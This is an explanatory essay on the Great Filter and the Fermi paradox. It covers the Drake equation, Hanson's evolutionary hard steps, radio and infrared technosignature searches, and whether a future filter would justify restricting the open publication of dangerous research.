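# The Great Filter and whether some technologies are too dangerous to share openly

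## The argument from a silent sky to withheld research

The Great Filter is the combined improbability of all the steps that lead from lifeless matter to a civilisation that expands visibly through space. The economist Robin Hanson named it in the 1990s, while trying to explain why astronomers see no trace of any such civilisation. Part of the filter may lie in humanity's past, in biological steps that almost never succeed, and part may lie ahead. One candidate for the later part is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and few survive. If such a technology exists, scientists' habit of publishing whatever they find could be fatal, and there would be a case for withholding some research.

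### Fermi's question and Drake's equation

The physicist Enrico Fermi raised the puzzle over lunch at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. Jones's *Where Is Everybody?* prints letters from Fermi's three lunch companions: Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Konopinski remembered the words as "But where is everybody?" and York as "Don't you ever wonder where everybody is?" Teller recalled that Fermi asked the question in the middle of an unrelated conversation, yet everyone understood at once that he meant extraterrestrials. The three disagreed about the year. Jones settled on the summer of 1950 because Konopinski recalled joking that day about a cartoon of flying saucers and stolen trash cans, which *The New Yorker* had printed that May.

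York remembered more than the others. In his account, Fermi went on to estimate the chance of earthlike planets, of life on them, and of that life producing something like humans, as well as how long high technology was likely to last. He concluded that visitors should have reached Earth long ago and many times over. Fermi then offered three possible reasons they had not: interstellar flight is impossible, nobody thinks it worth the effort, or technological civilisations do not last long enough. York warned that his memory of these last remarks was hazy. If he remembered correctly, the idea that civilisations tend to end early was part of the discussion from the start.

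The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that advanced civilisations are common and the absence of any sign of them. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that interstellar travel is feasible and that migration would fill the galaxy in a few million years, so the absence of settlers in the solar system means there are no extraterrestrials. The name came later, and *The Origin of the 'Fermi Paradox'* (2018) finds the history of the paradox much harder to trace than that of Fermi's lunchtime question. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) still starts from the absence of any sign of other civilisations, which the literature also calls the Great Silence.

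The expectation half of the paradox usually takes the form of an equation. The astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961 as an agenda for a meeting of about a dozen scientists at the Green Bank Observatory in West Virginia, and according to National Geographic (2014) he sketched it the day before they arrived. It reads

$$N = R_* \cdot f_p \cdot n_e \cdot f_l \cdot f_i \cdot f_c \cdot L$$

where $N$ is the number of civilisations in the Milky Way whose electromagnetic emissions people on Earth could detect. The SETI Institute's *SETI 101* defines the seven factors as follows:

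- $R_*$ is the number of stars suitable for intelligent life that form each year.
- $f_p$ is the fraction of those stars that have planets.
- $n_e$ is the number of planets per system with an environment suitable for life.
- $f_l$ is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears.
- $f_i$ is the fraction of living planets on which intelligence emerges.
- $f_c$ is the fraction of civilisations that develop technology with detectable signs.
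- $L$ is the average number of years for which a civilisation goes on producing those signs.

Drake compared the calculation to estimating the size of a university. If 1,000 students enter each year and each stays for four years, the university has about 4,000 students. The first six factors multiplied together give the number of new transmitting civilisations per year, and $L$ is how many years each one keeps transmitting. The Green Bank group guessed that about one new civilisation starts transmitting each year, which makes $N$ equal to $L$. Drake's figure of 10,000 civilisations assumes that each lasts 10,000 years; if they last a century, there are 100. Estimates of $N$ run from one to several million, since astronomers have reasonable values only for the first few factors. Self-destruction shortens $L$, and the equation assumes that a civilisation which falls silent never returns.

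### Why one expanding civilisation would be enough

Drake's equation concerns civilisations that stay at home and transmit signals. People could easily miss a faint or short-lived signal, so the failure of radio telescopes to detect one is only weak evidence that the galaxy is empty. The Great Filter argument concerns civilisations that spread through space, which are much harder to miss.

In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the standard calculation. He imagines a von Neumann probe, an uncrewed spacecraft that can build copies of itself. The probe lands on a planet or asteroid, mines raw materials, makes several replicas and launches them towards other stars, where they repeat the process. The galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so crossing it at a tenth of the speed of light takes a million years. Allowing time for each probe to set up its factory, Bostrom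 estimates that probes could reach every planet in the galaxy in about two million years. At a hundredth of the speed of light, he allows twenty million. Both figures are tiny compared with the billions of years that evolution took on Earth, and some planets are billions of years older than Earth. A civilisation that started even slightly early, by cosmic standards, would have reached every planet long ago.

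Bostrom grants that many civilisations might not want to expand. But he notes that life on Earth spreads wherever it can, that most resources lie in space, and that a civilisation with no interest in expansion might change its mind after fifty thousand years, a delay too short to matter. Most importantly, if a thousand civilisations stay home and one launches probes, that one fills the galaxy. So lack of interest can explain the silence only if it holds for every civilisation, at every time, and (unless each is very good at policing its members) for every faction inside each one.

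The spread would also have to leave visible marks. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, argues that colonists would rearrange what they found, because natural systems are rarely in the best form for their users. They might turn a star's asteroids into solar collectors, which would change the star's light. A small amount of nuclear waste dropped into a star would alter its spectrum, and a more advanced civilisation might take whole stars apart. But nobody has taken apart Jupiter or the Sun, and astronomers successfully explain the behaviour of nearby stars, the Milky Way and other galaxies by lifeless physical processes. Hanson's one data point is therefore that no civilisation close enough for its light and probes to have reached Earth has begun a lasting, visible expansion.

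### Hanson's nine stages

Hanson then asks what would have to happen for an ordinary star system to produce such an expansion. His best guess at the path has nine stages, and he says that the list is incomplete:

1. The right star system, including organic chemicals.
2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA, a molecule that can carry genetic information.
3. Simple single-celled life, like bacteria.
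4. Complex single-celled life, whose cells have internal structures such as a nucleus.
5. Sexual reproduction.
6. Multicellular life.
7. Tool-using animals with big brains.
8. Humanity's present stage.
9. A colonisation explosion.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) still starts from the list, but rewords stage eight as a technological society and stage nine as expansion that others could detect across interstellar distances.

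Let $n$ be the number of star systems that might have started along the path, and let $p$ be the chance that any one of them completes it. The expected number of visible expansions is then $n \times p$. Bostrom puts the number of stars in the observable universe at about $10^{22}$. Since people observe no expansions, $p$ cannot be much larger than one in $10^{22}$. To get $p$, multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on to the end. At least one of these chances must therefore be very small, or several must be fairly small.

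Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, work through an example of Hanson's that spreads the improbability evenly over eleven steps. Nine are biological hard steps (steps whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable), one is getting a suitable star and planet, and one is not destroying oneself afterwards. If each step has about one chance in a hundred, the chance of passing all eleven is one in $10^{22}$, which is low enough to roughly offset the number of stars without any single step being extremely improbable.

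Biologists have proposed plausible accounts of how each past step happened, which make the steps look fairly easy. Technological optimists have an equally plausible account of how humanity's descendants might settle the galaxy within a million years. If both were right, we should see engineering throughout the sky. We do not, so Hanson concludes that at least one step is far less probable than it looks, though the argument does not identify which. Supposing that life could reach the same end by quite different routes does not resolve the conflict, because with more routes we should expect more expansions, and the filter on the known route would have to be larger still.

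Humanity's prospects depend on how the improbability divides between a past filter, the part before its present stage (stage eight), and a future filter, the part after it. The probabilities of passing the two parts multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the whole filter is one in $10^{22}$. If the past steps account for one in $10^{20}$, then one civilisation in a hundred at humanity's stage goes on to expand. If they account for only one in $10^{12}$, the figure drops to one in ten billion. Easier past steps therefore mean worse prospects, which is why Bostrom hoped that probes to Mars would find no life there.

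### From a future filter to a deadly technology

A future filter could keep humanity from spreading to other stars without killing anyone. Hanson considers the possibility that fast travel between the stars is effectively impossible, in which case humanity might live for a very long time without leaving the solar system. Bostrom is concerned with an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential.

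The second half of that definition is needed because, as Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, extinction alone would leave out outcomes that seem about as bad. In one of her examples, a nuclear war or a pandemic leaves survivors at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns. In another, an oppressive regime takes permanent control of the world. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts the possibilities into extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature but irremediably flawed future, and ruin after a good start. By "humanity" he means intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the evolution of *Homo sapiens* into another species would not in itself count as an existential catastrophe.

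Existential catastrophes and filters overlap, but they are not the same. A permanent tyranny that spread from star to star would be an existential catastrophe, but it could not help explain a silent sky because astronomers elsewhere could see it. A contented civilisation that stayed on one planet would help explain the silence, though it might have suffered no catastrophe.

To work as a filter, a catastrophe has to strike nearly every civilisation. The fall of an empire delays a civilisation by a few thousand years, which is negligible on a cosmic timescale. Asteroids and supervolcanoes might destroy many civilisations, but chance would spare some, and those could fill the galaxy. Bostrom suggests that technological discovery is the most likely source of a more uniform catastrophe. He imagines a technology that virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations eventually discover, and whose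 discovery almost always leads to existential disaster.

### The five links

An argument from the silent sky to withheld research needs five claims, each of which someone could accept or reject separately:

1. The silence calls for a filter: some step between lifeless matter and visible expansion is very improbable.
2. Part of that filter lies ahead of humanity.
3. That part is a technology, which civilisations discover and then fail to survive.
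4. Open publication would bring the disaster on or make it likelier.
5. Restriction would help, at an acceptable cost.

Open publication means releasing results, methods, code or models to anyone, without conditions. A laboratory that makes a dangerous discovery can instead tell nobody, or tell only a few people it trusts. The fourth link is therefore a claim about what open publication adds to the discovery itself.

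Restriction covers any measure that limits who can learn or use something. These measures differ enormously in severity, so a person can accept the fifth link for a six-month delay but reject it for a ban. At the mild end, several experts who spoke to Axios for *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) pointed to a custom in computer security. People who find a serious flaw in a program tell its developers first, so that they can fix it before it is made public. In other fields, researchers might wait until a countermeasure is ready, or publish the result but hold back some details. Governments have gone further. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* describes limits on funding, such as the 1996 American amendment that barred federal funding for research in which scientists create, destroy or harm human embryos, as well as secrecy orders on patents under the Invention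 Secrecy Act of 1952 and bans such as the 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons.

Not every link depends on the first. If astronomers discovered that they had been mistaking the works of many expanding civilisations for natural objects, there would be no silence to explain, and the first three links would fail. If biologists instead proved the origin of life to be so rare that it accounts for the whole filter, the first link would stand, but the silence would give no reason to believe the second or third. In either case, there might still be a technology that could end civilisation and that publication would make available to more people. Sandberg argues for that danger without relying on the silence. He starts from Bostrom's conjecture that people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort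 effectively ceases. Some of those capabilities may be world-ending. Nuclear weapons happen to require rare materials and expensive plants, but nobody knew in advance that they would. Sandberg thinks civilisation could very plausibly have ended if household ingredients had been enough and the method had become widely known. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't rely on the silence either. It holds that some level of technology almost certainly devastates civilisation unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger.

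If the first three links hold, they provide a track record, which the study of a particular weapon or pathogen cannot. Almost every civilisation that reached this point would have failed, presumably including some that saw the danger and tried to avoid it. That would be a reason to take unproven dangers more seriously than the evidence for each one warrants. It would not settle whether the last two links hold, because a technology developed in a secret military programme could destroy its inventors even if none of the research was published.

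## Checking whether the silence needs a filter

The first step of the argument is that the silence needs a filter to explain it. This could be wrong in two obvious ways. We may never have had good reason to expect other civilisations, in which case their absence needs no explanation. Or they may exist, and astronomers may have missed them.

### The trouble with best guesses

The expectation that other civilisations exist is partly intuitive. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) traces it to the conviction that humanity is unlikely to be unique. People also reach it numerically, by choosing one best guess for each factor of the Drake equation and multiplying them. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this calculation creates the conflict with the silence. Scientists are uncertain about some of the factors by many orders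 of magnitude, and single guesses hide that uncertainty. The product then looks like a confident prediction of many civilisations, when the evidence supports only a wide range of possibilities, including that we are alone in the galaxy.

They show the effect with a made-up equation. It has nine factors, which multiply to give the chance that any one star produces a civilisation, and the galaxy has 100 billion stars. Each factor could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely and no connection between one factor and another. The best guess for each is the midpoint, 0.1, so the best guesses give

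$$10^{11} \times 0.1^9 = 100$$

civilisations. If the chance per star really were one in a billion, the probability that all 100 billion stars fail would be about $e^{-100}$, or roughly 4 in $10^{44}$. Anyone who trusted the best guesses would find an empty galaxy astonishing.

If a computer picks each factor at random from its range, multiplies the nine together, and repeats this many times, the average number of civilisations is still 100, but the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time. This is because a factor can never be more than double its best guess, but it can easily be a tenth of it or less. If three of the nine factors are 0.01 and the other six are 0.1, the expected number of civilisations falls from 100 to 0.1. If all nine are close to 0.2, it rises to about 51,000. A few very crowded galaxies therefore raise the average, while half of the draws give an expected number below about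 nine. Someone who knew only the ranges should have put the chance of an empty galaxy at more than one in five, so they wouldn't be shocked to find that they lived in one.

For the real factors, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord first collected the values that other researchers had published for each one and combined them at random. This gave a 30% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that it is alone in the observable universe. These figures may be too low, because published values probably lean towards optimism, since sceptics write fewer papers on the subject. The three researchers then gave each factor a range based on their own reading of the science, which raised the two chances to 52% and 38%.

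Those figures do not take the silence into account. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord include it, the chance that we are alone rises to between 53% and 99.6% for the galaxy, and to between 39% and 85% for the observable universe. The ranges are wide because the answer depends on how likely astronomers were to notice a civilisation if there was one. At the low ends the silence hardly matters, since each is only one percentage point above the figure before the update.

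This work explains why the silence should not surprise us, but it still implies a filter. In every simulated galaxy that comes out empty, some factor is tiny or several are small, as Hanson concluded. The silence is unsurprising because nobody had strong grounds to rule this out beforehand. The calculation also suggests which factor is likely to be small. Scientists know so little about how lifeless chemistry becomes life that the chance could be extraordinarily small, whereas their uncertainty about how long civilisations last covers a much narrower range. The silence therefore mostly lowers the estimate for the origin of life and has little effect on the estimate for survival. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord conclude that the rare step is probably in the past. Evidence that life and intelligence arise easily would overturn this, because short lifetimes would then have to explain much more of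 the silence.

*Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) treats every combination of eight parameters as a possible universe and identifies those in which the chance of contact is at most 5%, so that silence is the expected outcome. In many of these universes, life and intelligence take more than a billion years on average to appear. But these universes also tend to have short-lived spacefaring civilisations, and they form a continuum without distinct clusters. The silence therefore counts somewhat in favour of short lifetimes, though how much depends on how rare one already thought life might be.

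### How much of the sky astronomers have searched

A radio telescope can miss a signal because it points at the wrong star, listens at the wrong frequency, looks at the wrong time or isn't sensitive enough. *How Much SETI Has Been Done?*, a 2018 paper by Wright, Kanodia and Lubar on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI), treats each of these as a dimension of a "cosmic haystack". The haystack has three dimensions for position and five more for sensitivity, frequency, bandwidth, polarisation and how often the signal repeats. It reaches about as far as the centre of the galaxy and includes transmitters at least as strong as the planetary radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, which could send a beam equivalent to $10^{13}$ watts radiated in all directions.

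Wright and colleagues added up the large radio searches and found that they covered about $6 \times 10^{-18}$ of this haystack. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have examined about 8,000 litres, roughly a small swimming pool. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) gives an earlier, lower estimate by the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues, which ranges from $5 \times 10^{-26}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-18}$ depending on whether a transmitter lasts a hundred years or three billion. The middle of that range is equivalent to less than half a litre of seawater.

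*Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that these fractions count every part of the haystack equally, although much of it may have little or no chance of containing a signal. A search that covered the few likely places would look negligible by this measure. Limits that avoid this problem are also weak. Breakthrough Listen, a large radio search programme, observed 692 nearby stars in one campaign and found nothing. Wright and colleagues calculated that this result could not exclude a network of one-megawatt transmitters spaced less than a light-year apart and broadcasting constantly in all directions.

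Later searches have covered more stars. Croft (2026), in *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars*, looked for transmissions spread over a wide band of frequencies, which the usual narrow-band searches would miss. He compared a radio survey of the sky with the positions of stars within about 330 light-years. Fifty-one radio sources lined up closely with a star. Fifty of those stars were known natural emitters, and the remaining source turned out not to be at its star's position. When he measured the stars one by one, he found about as many detections as chance would produce.

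For a typical star, Croft could exclude a steady transmitter brighter than about 400 million watts per hertz. He cites an estimate that Earth's total radio leakage is about 400 watts per hertz, and that a civilisation using as much energy as its planet receives from its star might leak 400,000. A civilisation around a typical star in the sample could therefore leak a million times as much as ours, or a thousand times as much as the more advanced one, without being detected. According to *Inferring the rate of technosignatures from 60 yr of nondetection* (2023), we should expect sixty years without a detection if the search space is vast, but also if there is nothing to find.

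Infrared searches test Hanson's claim more directly, because they do not require anyone to be transmitting. A civilisation that captures a large share of its star's light, for instance with a swarm of collectors called a Dyson sphere, has to give off that energy as waste heat, which would make the star look too bright in the infrared. Project Hephaistos, a search by astronomers at Uppsala University and elsewhere, examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years and announced seven candidates in 2024. All were small red stars that gave off between 7% and 17% of their light as unexplained infrared. Dust can produce the same excess, but mostly around young stars, and these stars showed no signs of being young.

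WISE, the infrared telescope used for the search, has low resolution, so a dusty galaxy far behind a star can blend into it. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) reports an estimate that such galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to account for all seven candidates. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, checked two of them with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope. Each had a galaxy about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from the star, which produced the star's apparent excess of infrared light. The project's third paper (2026) treats background galaxies as the leading explanation for all seven candidates and three later ones, and further observations are under way.

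So the search of five million stars has found no confirmed Dyson sphere, but some of those stars could still have one. The project's earlier limits were strong only for spheres that cover most of their star, because natural dust can hide the heat of spheres that cover less.

Galaxies give a better test of expansion, because a civilisation that had spread through one might use a good part of its starlight. Astronomers call this a Type III civilisation, on a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. Type I uses the energy that reaches a planet, and Type II uses the output of a star. A 2015 survey of about 100,000 galaxies found none where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. Wright and colleagues call this a necessary first step but not a surprising result, because 85% is close to the most that any civilisation could use. According to *The Ĝ Infrared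 Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2026), the survey's limits lay between about 50% and 80%, and the astronomer Brian Lacki later found nothing among roughly three million galaxies. He concluded that Type III civilisations effectively do not exist in the observable universe.

The most recent limits are lower. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculate that at most about one in 6,000 nearby galaxies (0.016%) could host a civilisation that turns 21% or more of a Milky Way's starlight into waste heat at around room temperature. Lacki (2025), in *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations*, estimates that at most one in a million moderately large galaxies has radio emission on the Type III scale. But a civilisation that spread throughout its galaxy and used only 5% of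 the starlight could still have escaped the infrared surveys.

### Whether the search has gone far enough

Critics of the Great Filter say that the search has barely begun, so there is no silence to explain. Wilman and colleagues heard this objection when they discussed the idea at an astronomy symposium, and answered that the last of Hanson's steps is a colonisation explosion, which astronomers would already have noticed.

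Wright and colleagues dispute part of this reply. The absence of aliens on Earth shows that nobody has ever crossed the galaxy only if any spacecraft that reached the solar system would have led to permanent settlement. Humans can fly almost anywhere on Earth within days but have not settled everywhere, and most spots show no obvious trace of people or machines. Nobody can be confident even that the solar system contains no alien machines today, because astronomers have hardly looked. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman (2020), in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter*, also mention models in which settlers spread across the galaxy but leave some planets, including Earth, apparently untouched. They add that we might still expect to detect the settlers elsewhere.

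That last point helps Hanson, whose claim never depended on Earth alone. He argues that if settlers had skipped the solar system but used most of the nearby stars, those stars should look unnatural to us. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that there are no other civilisations, or that no probe has ever passed through, but much weaker against the claim that nobody has rebuilt a large part of our galaxy or its neighbours. The first link needs only this weaker claim. Hanson's reply assumes that colonists would build on a scale we could detect. If they travelled widely but built little, the present searches would have missed them.

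### What one exception does to the other explanations

Several explanations allow for many civilisations and still predict a quiet sky. Bostrom points out that one expanding civilisation would be enough to fill the galaxy, so any of these explanations can fail completely even if it works for 99% of civilisations.

The idea that civilisations stay at home is the most likely to fail this test. Suppose that 10,000 civilisations have been able to expand, and that each independently had a one in a hundred chance of ever doing so. The chance that none of them did is about 2 in $10^{44}$. For silence to have at least a 50% chance, each civilisation's probability of expanding would have to be below about one in 14,000. If there have been only ten civilisations, a probability of one in a hundred gives a 90% chance of silence, but then the explanation is mostly that civilisations are rare.

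The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman argued for that degree of uniformity. They thought that a civilisation either destroys itself with nuclear weapons or loses its territorial and aggressive instincts, and that this change must reach nearly every individual. Hanson replies that they give no reason to expect such reliability. He knows of no evidence that the urges to colonise and to wage war go together, so eliminating the warlike would not necessarily eliminate the colonisers. Even if some crisis removed the urge to expand, the urge would return wherever people still varied and competed, because those who had it would leave more descendants. To prevent this, a world government would have to control child-bearing, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas, and nearly every civilisation would need such a government.

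Difficult interstellar travel is a better explanation for the silence if the obstacle is physical, because no determined minority can escape a law of nature. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also list economic, political, moral and biological obstacles, but these could easily differ between civilisations, and each obstacle would have to stop every civilisation. A physical limit would have to be severe, since even the slower of Bostrom's probes would be fast enough to fill the galaxy, and Hanson thinks that slow, self-sufficient ships would be nearly feasible now if humanity were rich enough to build them. But a lower top speed would also shrink the region from which anyone could have reached us by now, so there would be fewer failures to explain and the filter could be smaller.

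If interstellar travel is impossible, or if no civilisation is interested in it, that would still be a filter, though perhaps a harmless one. A civilisation confined to its own star system could still build collectors around its star, and the Hephaistos search might detect the largest of them.

Only hidden civilisations would remove the need for a filter altogether, because they would have already expanded without our noticing. In the best-known version of this idea, the zoo hypothesis, advanced civilisations know about humanity and keep out of sight. Bostrom does not see how anyone could conclusively rule this out, but he sets it aside as less plausible than other answers.

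Hanson argues that, to explain the silence, a nature reserve would have to include almost all the matter we can see. Hiding only the Sun's neighbourhood, or even the Milky Way, would not be enough, because our galaxy looks like the others around it. The reserve's keepers would have to agree on how it should look and punish everyone who broke the rules. According to a calculation that Hanson cites, the energy of one star could power an occasional narrow radio signal that people at our stage could detect from anywhere in the universe, so a single renegade could reveal the whole arrangement.

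The test assumes that civilisations make their choices separately, which may be wrong. If travel faster than light were possible, the first civilisation to expand could spread everywhere before the others appeared and force them all to leave the stars alone, so there would be no exceptions. Without such travel, the stars would be left alone only if the great majority of civilisations came to want to preserve nature and restraint did not put them at a serious military disadvantage.

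The idea that civilisations are hidden could also pass the test if there were a physical reason we couldn't detect them. Perhaps the best way to use a star always leaves it looking natural, or astronomers misunderstand stars so badly that they mistake engineered ones for natural ones. Hanson thought such revisions of physics were less plausible than a series of biological steps that each take about thirty billion years on average.

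## Judging whether the filter lies behind us or ahead

If a filter explains why we see no sign that other civilizations have rebuilt the galaxies around us, humanity's prospects depend on how much of that filter life on Earth has already passed. We can't judge this well from the absence of such signs alone. Better evidence might come from the history of life on Earth, from other planets or, more controversially, from the fact that we exist.

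### What the silence implies by itself

We can represent our ignorance of the past filter by assuming that the chance of a star producing a civilisation like ours lies between $10^{-40}$ and 1, with every power of ten in that range equally likely. In a hopeful future, nearly every civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. We would then see no other civilisations among the $10^{22}$ stars in the observable universe only if that chance is below about $10^{-22}$, which is true for 18 of the 40 powers of ten. In a grim future, only one civilisation in a thousand goes on to expand. About a thousand could then have reached our stage with no visible result, so the chance need only be below $10^{-19}$, which is true for 21 of the 40 powers.

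The silence therefore favours the grim future by only 21 to 18. Someone who first thought the two futures equally likely should raise the chance of the grim one from 50% to 54%. The silence favours even grimmer futures only a little more. If one civilisation in a million expands, the ratio is 24 to 18. If none ever does, silence is certain whatever the past filter is, and the ratio is still only 40 to 18. A future filter adds little to the explanation because a strong past filter would already explain the silence well.

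A future filter can be a small part of the whole filter and still be deadly. In Hanson's calculation, eleven steps each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, and only the last, not destroying ourselves, is still ahead of us. That step accounts for only two of the 22 powers of ten, yet it leaves us a 99% chance of failure. Bostrom likewise argues that finding a past filter would not show that we are safe, since intelligent life could be both extremely unlikely to arise and very unlikely to last.

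The ratio of 21 to 18 depends on treating a past filter of $10^{-40}$ as at least as plausible as one of $10^{-5}$. Anything that rules out the strongest past filters makes the ratio worse for us.

### Hard steps in the history of life

The main argument for a strong past filter comes from timing. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took nearly five billion years to appear on Earth, roughly half the Sun's total lifetime. Evolution and the burning of stars are unrelated processes, so there is no obvious reason for the two times to be similar. If intelligence usually took much less time than a star lasts, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and on the rare planets where it does appear before the star fails, it will tend to appear late. Carter concluded that our evolution included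 at least one hard step, and that beings like us are rare.

Hanson explains the effect with locks. Someone has one hour to open five combination locks in order, by trial and error. The locks have one, two, three, four and five dials, so on average they would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. About one attempt in ten thousand succeeds within the hour. In those successes, the first two locks take about their usual times, 0.0096 and 0.075 hours on average, and the third takes 0.20 hours. The fourth and fifth each take 0.24 hours, although the fifth is ten times harder, and the average time left is also 0.24 hours.

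The two hardest locks take about the same time in successful attempts because, whether a lock needs ten hours on average or a hundred, its chance of opening stays almost constant throughout a single hour. If evolution works in the same way, we cannot infer from the fossil record how hard a hard step was. We should, however, find hard steps spread roughly evenly through time, with a gap of similar length between the last one and the end of the planet's habitability. For $n$ hard steps in a habitable period $T$, the average gap is $T/(n+1)$, and the chance of finishing them all grows in proportion to $T^n$.

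Researchers have estimated the number of hard steps from the gap between the last step and the end of Earth's habitable period. Carter's first estimate was one or two, when scientists thought that Earth's biosphere would last about as long again as it already had. Later climate models cut the time remaining for complex life to about a billion years, which implies more steps. Carter raised his estimate to five or six, and in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) he asked whether the origin of life was one of them. In the 1990s Hanson estimated seven to nine, spaced about 0.3 billion years apart. His eleven-step calculation uses the upper figure of nine and supposes that each biological step would normally take about thirty billion years, a hundred times longer than it took here. If there were nine hard steps in a habitable period of 5.4 billion years, the final gap would be at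 least 1.1 billion years about one time in eight, so his count is somewhat high for the modern figures but not ruled out.

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues fixed the number of steps at four and used their dates on Earth to estimate how long each would normally take. They chose the origin of life, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction and intelligence, and left out multicellular life, which has probably arisen more than forty times. For each step, they began by treating every order of magnitude of waiting time as equally likely, down to a minimum close to the time a bacterium takes to divide. They then updated on the dates, allowing for the fact that nobody would exist to observe them if any step had taken too long.

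"The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life Is Rare" finds that the expected waiting times for key evolutionary transitions probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. Under starting assumptions the paper treats as reasonable, there is a substantial probability that fewer than one habitable planet in $10^{24}$ produces intelligent life. That would be rare enough for us to be alone in the observable universe, and the past filter would then be easily strong enough to explain the absence of other civilizations without a filter ahead of us.

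Much of this result comes from the starting assumptions. As the expected waiting time for a step goes to infinity, the likelihood of the dates we observe levels off at a constant above zero. The dates are therefore evidence against very quick steps, but we can't use them to distinguish a step that normally takes a hundred billion years from one that takes a billion times longer. The probability we end up giving to extremely long waiting times depends on how much we gave them at the start. To justify allowing for such times, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that an average-sized protein can fold into more than $10^{285}$ shapes. Living things have evolved proteins that find the right shape in seconds, but there was no evolution before life, so an origin of life that needed a similar search could take almost any length of time.

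The paper lists what would overturn its conclusion, including evidence that a step happened more than once and a model that explains the long delays without rare chance events. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) try to supply both in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

Evolutionary steps are usually called improbable because they seem to have happened only once. All organisms with nuclei descend from one ancestor, for example, but other lineages could have developed nuclei and died out without leaving recognisable fossils. Biologists long thought that complex cells had gained the ability to photosynthesise only once, when one of them absorbed a bacterium over a billion years ago. They then realised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had absorbed a different bacterium around 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella*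 are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would almost certainly not know that the step had happened twice.

An easy step can also happen only once if the first lineage to take it stops others from doing the same. The first organisms to release oxygen may have outcompeted any that were evolving the same ability, and the oxygen they released destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

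Mills and colleagues attribute the delays to a lack of oxygen. Earth's air held almost none until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen did not settle near its present level until about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53% to 59% of today's level, so they could not have lived on Earth for the first 91% of its history. Cells with nuclei need far less, but they probably still could not have evolved before the first rise in oxygen. On this account, humans evolved late because Earth could not support them earlier, and Carter was wrong to assume that nothing could have delayed evolution.

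Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and their alternative has gaps. Oxygen cannot explain when life began, because life began without it. It also does not fully explain when cells with nuclei appeared, because there was enough oxygen for them by about 2.2 billion years ago, several hundred million years before the earliest evidence of them. The rise of oxygen also needs an explanation. If it was bound to happen once organisms were producing the gas, as some models suggest, no improbable step remains. If it was a fluke, the hard step was geological rather than biological, and it is still behind us. Earth may also have needed the right mass and composition from the start, which would also be part of the past filter.

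The dates fit both accounts, but the accounts have different implications for our future. Mills and colleagues say the Great Filter depends on the hard-steps model, but Hanson's argument needs only that the whole path to visible expansion is improbable. If every biological step was easy and suitable planets are common, the improbability must lie ahead of us. The account from Mills and colleagues is therefore bad news for anyone who accepts that the silence needs a filter.

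### Humanity's early date

Hard steps also make it puzzling that we are here so early. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of two thousand. If there are six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to complete them. Most civilisations should therefore arise around small, long-lived stars, far in the future. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calculates that if some planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humanity is among the earliest 1% of civilisations under nearly all the paper's assumptions. With six hard steps, humanity is still among roughly the earliest 10% even if no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years.

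In one explanation for why humanity appeared so early in the universe's history, some civilisations are "loud", meaning that they expand quickly, last indefinitely and visibly change the regions they occupy. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise under an empty sky. Any civilisation that sees an empty sky must therefore have appeared before then, so humanity's early date is no longer surprising.

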